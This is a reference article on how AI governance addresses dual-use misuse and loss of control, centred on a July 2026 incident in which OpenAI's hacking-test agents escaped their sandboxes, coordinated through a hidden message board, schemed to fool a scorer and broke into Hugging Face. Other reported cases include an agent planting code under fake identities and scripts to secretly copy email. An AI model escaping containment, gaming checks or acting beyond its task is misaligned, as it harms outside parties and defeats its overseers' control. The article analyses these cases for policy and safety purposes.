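# Dual-use AI and loss of control: which governance tools serve both problems

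## What dual-use AI and loss of control mean

Dual-use AI is an AI model whose capabilities serve legitimate work but could also help cause severe harm, especially in hacking and biology. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. The same skill can lead to both problems. A model that finds security flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. An agent is an AI model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites. If it can find security flaws, it can also exploit one during a task without being told to.

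Public bodies differ in which of the two problems they focus on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation focused mainly on risks such as cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while South Korea's AI Safety Institute had loss of control within its mandate. The tools available for the two problems are much the same: tests, safeguards, security rules, audits and incident reports. Some work on both problems and some on only one, mostly because of what the two terms cover.

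### The American definition of 2023

Export officials used the term "dual use" long before AI, for goods with both civilian and military applications. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the term a legal meaning for AI. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by how it is built. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, without labels from people). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and it can be applied in a wide range of contexts.

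The rest of the definition concerned ability. The model had to show, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples, side by side:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for vulnerabilities and their exploitation, against many kinds of target;
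- allowing the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons and cyberattack examples suggest a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. The last example could describe either a person using a model to evade oversight or a model evading oversight by itself. In both cases, the definition depended on what the model could do, so a model able to deceive its overseers met it even if it had never done so. That is sensible for a rule that has to apply before any harm occurs, but it leaves out what a model does when left to choose, which also affects how likely loss of control is.

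Under the order, models met the definition even if their developers added technical safeguards to keep users from the unsafe capabilities. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained the reason in a commentary for CNAS (2023): further training that costs a few hundred dollars is often enough to modify a finished model, and it can easily remove the refusals that a company has trained in. The definition has no equivalent provision for safeguards that restrain the model itself, although it lists evasion of control among the same capabilities.

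President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. He kept the idea in his own 2026 order, number 14409, which sets up a category of "covered frontier models". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Congressional Research Service likens the order's treatment of these models to that of older dual-use technologies such as sensors.

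Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, is a current example of dual-use AI. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and develop attacks on them without human guidance, even in many well-defended systems. Defenders want this ability so they can repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports OpenAI's statement. It also quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who calls such models potentially "legitimate tools for cyber defence" while he investigates the company over incidents involving them.

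### Two meanings of misuse

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI model. ITWeb describes a case from the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents in a Russian espionage operation altered and rebuilt malicious software each time security programs detected it. This was misuse because the people running the operation intended the spying and the agents followed their instructions.

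In the LessWrong post *Two different meanings of “misuse”*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the word covers two problems that need different remedies. In the first, weak actors gain the means to do great harm. The usual example is a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that seriously tried to produce biological weapons and failed; a good enough model might have supplied what its members lacked. This is a grave danger only where AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. In the second, powerful actors gain still more power over everyone else. Such an actor might be a head of government who uses AI to make a seizure of power permanent, or the chief executive of an AI company.

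A developer can guard against the cult by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This does much less against the chief executive, who also has authority over the training. Shlegeris looks instead to transparency and to governance of the people at the top, and he complains that developers present work on the first problem as if it dealt with both. A reply on the forum points out that a chief executive whose model refuses to help with a coup needs a version without refusals, and a company can make such versions hard to obtain. Refusal training therefore has some value against insiders too, but only if somebody inside the company can say no to the chief executive.

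Other writers have given the second meaning its own name. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts very bad outcomes into overlapping families and lists concentration of power alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, questions the border between misuse and misalignment (a gap between what an AI system pursues in practice and what its developer or user intended). If one AI system gives another an input that leads it to do something bad, the technical problem resembles that of a person persuading a model to ignore its safeguards. The talk adds that, for governance, both problems change radically depending on who the actor is.

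That is a fair point about the technical work, but a less persuasive reason to drop the distinction. Rules about who may use a model are meant to keep out users with bad intentions, so they have nobody to exclude when no such user is involved.

### Degrees of loss of control

A real case from the mild end occurred in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to win approval, but the project's human maintainer refused. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within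 an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions and found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, also an opinion piece, warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products, because the test conditions served to expose the models' maximum capability.

Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, a multi-government scientific review, required in 2025 that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same phrase. The Consensus applies it both to AI systems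 that actively undermine control and to societies that passively cede control.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, shows how far apart these wordings are. It describes a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the European wording but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because regaining control was simple.

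Usage has since moved towards the wide sense. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control in a September 2026 report as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The wide sense is also more useful for governance, provided that it distinguishes degrees of severity, because it covers everything from a deleted database to the end of human government.

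Stix and colleagues supply such a scale. It measures severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once under way). Their lowest degree, Deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. They took the threshold between Deviation and Bounded from a 2011 US national risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation.

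The scale is based on little evidence. The group extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so the two always match in their data. In practice they surely can differ, since a catastrophic command may be over in a second and a harmless program may be very hard to remove. The lowest estimate among the 12 scenarios is about $30 billion, so no scenario from the literature falls under Deviation, where both the deleted database and the British test belong. The category names are still useful, as long as the boundaries between them aren't treated as measurements.

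The top of the scale also needs a correction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates two cases that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* groups together when it describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". If recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless and only earlier preparation helps. Gruetzemacher includes in this case both human extinction and futures in which humanity survives, permanently at the margins. Where recovery is possible, he distinguishes accidents from adversarial cases. Accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, call for automatic cut-offs like the trading halts on stock exchanges. A system that works against its overseers will adapt to whatever they do, so they need measures they can escalate.

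On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for training and testing agents, which define what counts as an "SI control incident". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump has ordered the government to use instead of AI.) *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, explains that an agent must take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. Events that only came close are near-misses. These probably include a case from OpenAI, reported by Hindustan Times, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

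"Uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do, for instance through a prompt injection, which is text planted where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. This gives a workable boundary between the two problems. The operator has lost control of a hijacked agent, but a person intended the harm, so the case counts as misuse.

None of this establishes that small deviations grow into large ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios and concludes that regulators should keep monitoring the components that would enable them. This finding is compatible with the British test if it is read as applying to the upper degrees of loss of control. The incidents so far are evidence that agents exceed their instructions, but much weaker evidence about what happens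 when nobody can stop the run.

### A simple decomposition

The two formulas below, which are this reference's own simplification, make the difference between the problems easier to see. "Expected" means the average number over some period, say a year.

Expected misuse events = would-be attackers × share with access to the model × chance that the model makes the attempt succeed.

Expected loss-of-control events = agent runs × chance of a harmful unauthorised action per run × chance that nobody stops it in time.

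Both resemble published frameworks. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* breaks misuse into a chain of stages, starting with malicious actors gaining access to the capabilities they need. For loss of control, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They multiply the three scores because, they argue, the risk is high only when all three coincide. Across 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with the rate at which the models completed a harmful objective undetected in simulations. The result is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence for the framework, because the researchers built the simulated scenarios from the same components as the score.

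All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 10% of them have access to the model, and 1% of those with access succeed in an attack that would have failed without it. That gives 1,000 × 10% × 1% = 1 misuse event. Suppose also that agents complete 1,000,000 runs, 1 run in 100,000 includes a harmful unauthorised action, and 5% of these actions are not stopped. That gives 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 5% = 0.5 loss-of-control events. Suppose 200,000 of the runs are internal use, meaning the developer's own training, testing and research, and the rest are customer use.

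| Change (invented numbers) | Misuse events | Loss-of-control events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| A less capable model halves the chance of a successful attack and of a harmful unauthorised action | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Identity checks cut attackers' access from 10% to 1%; other customers stay | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The developer bars all outsiders | 0 | 0.1 |
| Better monitoring cuts unstopped actions from 5% to 1% | 1 | 0.1 |

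Lower capability reduces both numbers, because an agent that cannot break into a system will not do so for anyone else or for itself. The size of the effect on loss of control is uncertain. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, models from OpenAI and Google with similar capability scores, failed at quite different rates, so capability alone does not determine the chance per run. Lower capability also deprives defenders of the same tool, which the table leaves out.

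Barring outsiders ends misuse by outsiders until somebody steals the model. It also removes the customers' runs, so the loss-of-control figure drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The remaining 0.1 is what internal use contributed before the bar, and it will rise if the developer spends the freed computing power on more runs of its own. The bar does not reduce the second kind of misuse that Shlegeris describes, which is misuse by people who lawfully control a model, because 100% of them have access both before and after it.

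The formulas count events regardless of size, so a deleted database counts as much as an epidemic. They also don't show whether events cluster. One badly configured test environment affects every run inside it, and an average of half an event a year may mean several years with none and then many in a week. Such clusters are easiest to imagine in internal testing. According to Hindustan Times, the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at OpenAI. Restrictions on customers would not have applied to them.

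## How one capability produced both problems: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Developers run such tests largely to assess the risk of misuse, meaning how much a model could help an attacker, and to decide which safeguards it needs before release. During this test, without being told to, agents escaped the environment OpenAI had built to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A test of misuse risk had therefore led to a loss of control.

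### The test and the models

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit one particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it runs the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, to find out the most a model can do. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet.

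Two models took part in the intrusion, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and without payment.

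### What OpenAI's teams saw, and when

OpenAI's technical report dates the first sign of trouble to 8 May, during training and two months before the intrusion. An agent had received a task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and at one point tried to reach the internet through a software service that many agents shared. Four days later, another agent stuck on a similar task used the same service to leave a note asking whether anyone had the missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. The table shows what happened next.

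| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access and closed the routes they knew of; rebuilding the service also wiped the message board |
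| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Kept working on OpenAI's own network | After Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July started an investigation; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July |

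The alert of 27 June deserves the most attention because the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the message board, but they decided that the test could go on. A week later, the leaders who dealt with the failed service did not know that the message board existed or why communication between the agents mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Somebody in the company had known about the message board for roughly six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to stop the tests had connected the evidence. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

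OpenAI then took another week to discover that its own agents were the intruders, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By that time Hugging Face had found them, contained them and told the public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate restructuring, stresses that many of the steps were human decisions: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do on finding that agents were coordinating, and how soon to start again after a partial repair.

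The activity went unnoticed despite its scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customers' data or its products.

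Other developers then reviewed their own tests, and Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* says the companies had not known about these breaches. Before Meta's announcement, KQED had warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean that nothing similar had happened to them. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

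### Why the agents attacked another company

Unsolvable tasks explain much of it. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym itself estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than any customer gets, and agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

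Wijk and colleagues found that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had been given an impossible task, were mainly looking for clues to how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI's first statement had described the intrusion as a search for the answers, but within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the software at all. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the information they were looking for could not have improved their scores.

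OpenAI traces the underlying habits to training. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Such rewards make a model more likely to repeat the behaviour, and OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the prototype's training runs. It also thinks that training agents to work in teams taught them to look for partners even where none were allowed. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One stopped because attacking a real company seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, as though someone with authority had approved.

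Two further causes lay outside the models. OpenAI used programs to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Its staff also had no clear rules on when to escalate a warning or who could stop a run.

The independent investigation supports only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and supplied the data. Their scope excluded the company's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's word on both. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no case of it lying. The counts of agents and messages are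 probably sound, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them. Their account of what motivated the agents is more tentative.

### A failure of alignment or a failure of security

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees the incident as a failure of alignment. The Straits Times quotes him describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and warning that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. Much of the evidence supports his view. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and went ahead. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part. A few declined, and some even acted to stop the transfer of private data, so the models could recognise the limit and keep to it.

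However, the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure outside their remit. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave the agents the standing instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. These experiments were preliminary, but they are evidence against the idea that the agents were set on breaking out whatever the circumstances. The lower rate is less reassuring when many agents are running. A hundredth of 700 agents is still 7, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face, which hundreds then copied.

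Many cybersecurity specialists attribute the intrusion to ordinary negligence instead. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that some experts think the company is wrongly blaming the technology. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* goes further, calling superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink" and arguing that talk about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now.

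Negligence also explains much of the incident. OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents share a service, left its best monitors off and dismissed an alert. On 19 July, agents took over a machine in its network through a flaw that was already public. But negligence doesn't explain everything. The agents escaped the sandbox through previously unknown flaws, and when OpenAI closed the routes it had found on 5 and 6 July, they had a new one by 8 July. Repairing known weaknesses, the standard response to an intrusion, gained the company about two days.

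The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine the two readings in an essay for their publication AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model itself, from control, which works from outside it, for example by isolating or monitoring agents. They agree with the security specialists that known control methods would have prevented the intrusion, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they don't think decades-old security methods will be enough for agents that keep improving. Alignment has so far received most of the attention and investment, so they expect additional effort to achieve more if it goes into control, including standards for how AI companies organise themselves.

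Both approaches assume that the operator wants the agent to behave. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither helps against malicious users, so society needs downstream defences, such as better protection of the systems that attackers would target. They also concede that in their earlier work they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise during a model's development.

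OpenAI's findings partly support the claim that control would have worked. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors with the incident in mind, and a monitor naturally does well on a case its makers have just studied. The events of June also suggest that a better monitor alone would not have been enough, since people had already received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule addresses that problem more directly by requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe kind of alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

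Filters and trained refusals stop some people who use a model through its developer's service, so the claim about malicious users is too sweeping. These safeguards fail against people who run their own copy of the model or who decide whether they are on.

OpenAI could not have solved the loss-of-control problem just by turning on the misuse filters it uses for customers. According to the OpenAI technical report, those filters were off but would have flagged the agents' work in ExploitGym as unsafe. They would also have flagged the assigned work, because the whole test consisted of hacking, and OpenAI could not have measured anything. A filter that detects hacking does not distinguish an attack the developer ordered from one that nobody ordered. To make that distinction, OpenAI needed a monitor that compared each action with the task.

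### The objection that machines have no will

Some critics reject the idea that the agents went rogue. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. It argues that OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, huge budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, and that they then applied tactics that training had rewarded, many of which human hackers have used for decades. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* similarly argues that the agents were only optimising for the goal OpenAI had set them, and were not ambitious or loyal to a collective.

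This account of the mechanism fits what OpenAI and the investigators found. The Straits Times lists three ways people expect AI to cause harm: someone uses it for a deliberate attack, it does damage while pursuing a goal a human assigned, or it develops a goal that conflicts with humans. The July intrusion is an example of the second. The agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had given them, and the published evidence can be explained without assuming they had any further goal.

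The objection doesn't clearly make the case less worrying. As the UN panel and the European code use the term, loss of control concerns whether people can reliably direct and stop a system. For several days, OpenAI could not stop agents that it didn't know were loose. War on the Rocks finds the explanation without malice the more troubling one. If concealment is a good way to get a high score, any system trained to get high scores may learn to conceal things, even without hostility. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

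Breakthrough Journal also argues that misalignment is an incoherent idea, because people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction (to make a bioweapon, say) and when it doesn't. Specifying whose intention counts removes the confusion. A model that helps with the bioweapon does what the user intended and what the developer tried to prevent. In July, OpenAI was the only user, and the agents departed from what it intended.

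The journal's point about evidence is stronger. It notes that every prominent incident involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits, and it sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception because it is a commercial model and about one in twenty of the agents involved ran on it, but its hacking filters were off. The case therefore supports the fairly limited conclusion that a model may behave acceptably as a product but very differently inside the company that makes it.

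### Whether the line between misuse and misalignment still matters

Richard Ngo proposed in 2024 that people give up the distinction. His talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research he had done at OpenAI, starts from the change from tools to agents. A person who misuses a tool carries out the harmful act, while a person who misuses an agent gives it an instruction and the agent does the rest alone. What follows looks much the same as if the agent had started by itself. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that it is the right basis for sorting dangers.

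He supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers need to monitor their models for misalignment and their users for misuse, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Detecting a model that behaves well until circumstances prompt it to switch to a hidden plan is nearly the same problem as detecting a model in which someone has planted a secret trigger.

Ngo thinks the size of the actor is what matters for governance. People who worry about terrorists with bioweapons may want to keep powerful models closed, while people who worry about states may want them open, because states will have such models anyway and everyone else needs them for defence. Ngo proposes the replacement term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He says that nobody usually needs to know who is in charge inside the coalition.

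During the July intrusion, Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous system of AI agents was attacking it, contained the attack and began its forensic work before it knew whether a criminal, a state or nobody had sent the agents. Its defences would have been just as useful in each case. The intrusion was also evidence about misuse. Several safety experts told Fortune that it appeared to put OpenAI's models at "critical", the highest danger level in the company's own policy (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents like these deliberately.

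Ngo's replacement category fits the case less well. The agents took over servers and accounts, but they did so to pass a test, and no human at OpenAI was trying to seize anything. A definition that requires an attempt to grab power would probably leave out the best-documented loss of control so far. The first step also mattered for ending the danger, because a criminal who had launched the same attack would have had no reason to stop it. Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it stopped the active tests and shut down the prototype's model family, most of it by 23 July and one overlooked version on 29 July.

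Deterrence also depends on the distinction. KQED quotes a commentator who says that if people had carried out the same intrusion, it would probably have been a crime under American hacking law and would have led to an indictment or sanctions. That prospect can deter a person considering using a model for an attack, but it does not deter an agent. War on the Rocks describes agents that took steps they expected to end their own runs because other agents would gain information.

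The threat of legal consequences has to fall on the developer, but existing hacking law is poorly suited to that. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins explains in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a site, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Liability for carelessness, which would cover a company that ignores an alert, seems more suitable.

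The two problems also require monitoring different parties. Checks on customers help against misuse, but in July there was no customer misusing the system. OpenAI needed to monitor its own agents, and someone outside the company needed to monitor OpenAI. As War on the Rocks notes, outside scrutiny began only after OpenAI had detected the problem, and on terms OpenAI set.

Finally, the two problems arise at different stages. An outsider can misuse a model only once it has been released or stolen, so a check just before release comes in time for most of that risk. But the agents at OpenAI were already sending each other unauthorised messages in May, during training. The prototype that did most of the damage would never have had a pre-release check, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

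## Which models, risks and stages the rules cover

How far an AI rule reaches depends on which models it covers, which harms it addresses, and at which stage it applies (training, internal use or release). A model can fall outside a rule on any one of these. For example, OpenAI's unreleased prototype fell outside any check tied to release.

Four instruments show how differently drafters have made these choices:

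- Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to cooperate with the US government before they release their models. Its text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- SB 53 is a California law of September 2025 with civil penalties. The archive of AI legislation AGORA reproduces it in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).
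- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The part that matters here is the safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.
- NIST AI 800-1 is draft guidance for developers, also voluntary, from an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second draft is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

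| Instrument | Models | Harms | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Cyberattack | Mainly the weeks before release to selected partners |
| SB 53 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, and evading control, all above a damage threshold | Internal use and release |
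| EU Code | The most advanced general-purpose models, presumed from 10²⁵ operations | CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The model's whole life, with the fullest duties before release |
| NIST AI 800-1 | General-purpose models with dangerous abilities | Deliberate misuse | From planning to after release |

### Computing power, capability or company size

Computing power here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is the easiest test to apply because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the rule will cover the model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's thresholds each year, to look for definitions that let developers know this in advance and that outsiders can verify.

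But the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, the category with the strictest duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall into that category. In a statement published with the final version, they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold. They urged the European Commission to update it, to let developers contest the presumption quickly, or to take capability into account. They also wanted a safety unit of 100 people at the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, since covering many models is of little use without enough staff to read the reports.

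California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later training as well as the original run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to train it to work as an agent. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the finished agent even though it didn't cover the original model. This makes sense for loss of control because OpenAI traced many of the July agents' habits to that kind of later training.

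Order 14409 covers models based on direct tests of their capability, not on computing power. It tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A capability test can pick out a dangerous model even if it took little computing power to train, and leave out a model that took a lot but isn't dangerous. But nobody can run the test until a model exists. Outsiders also can't check a classified threshold, and developers learn the results only where the government thinks it appropriate.

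Rules can limit the burden by exempting smaller companies from some duties. SB 53 exempts a developer from most of its duties if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year. The developer must still publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a single model is, and the legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day need legislation too. Revenue better indicates how many agents a company can afford to run, which also affects the expected number of loss-of-control events.

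### Which harms count

Order 14409 uses only hacking as the test for its special category, dropping the other two dangerous abilities named in President Biden's 2023 order. This test still helps somewhat against loss of control, because a good hacking benchmark would identify models able to break out of a sandbox, as the July agents did. But it could miss a model that evades oversight by other means, such as deceiving the staff who review its work. It also measures only what a model can do, not whether it will attack without being told to.

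The order's section on crime is also aimed at people. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including agents, to break into computers. That description is a poor fit for a developer whose agents break in against its wishes.

SB 53 covers both problems. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of the following:

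- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The clause on evading control doesn't require a malicious user, deception or a particular motive, so it would cover agents that were only trying to pass a test. It also avoids the argument about whether machines have a will of their own.

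The clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model works without meaningful human oversight. It covers a criminal who launches an agent and leaves it alone, but apparently not one who supervises every step, even if the damage is identical. By contrast, the criminal section of Order 14409 applies to anyone who uses AI to break into computers, however closely that person directs the model.

For loss of control, the damage threshold matters more than the wording of the clauses. The threshold is $1 billion, close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues used to separate Deviation, their mildest degree, from Bounded loss of control. Nobody has reported losses on that scale from the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer must still plan for the risk, because the law concerns what could foreseeably happen, and an agent's break-in at one company is good evidence of what it could do to another.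 But the definition covers only a "single incident", which excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. A thousand unrelated break-ins costing $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage, yet none would meet the definition.

The law also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. NIST AI 800-1 similarly covers only the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do. This comparison, known as uplift, makes sense for misuse because attackers have other tools. It has no obvious equivalent for loss of control. If an agent damages a company's servers on its own initiative, there is no attacker whose other options could serve as a baseline.

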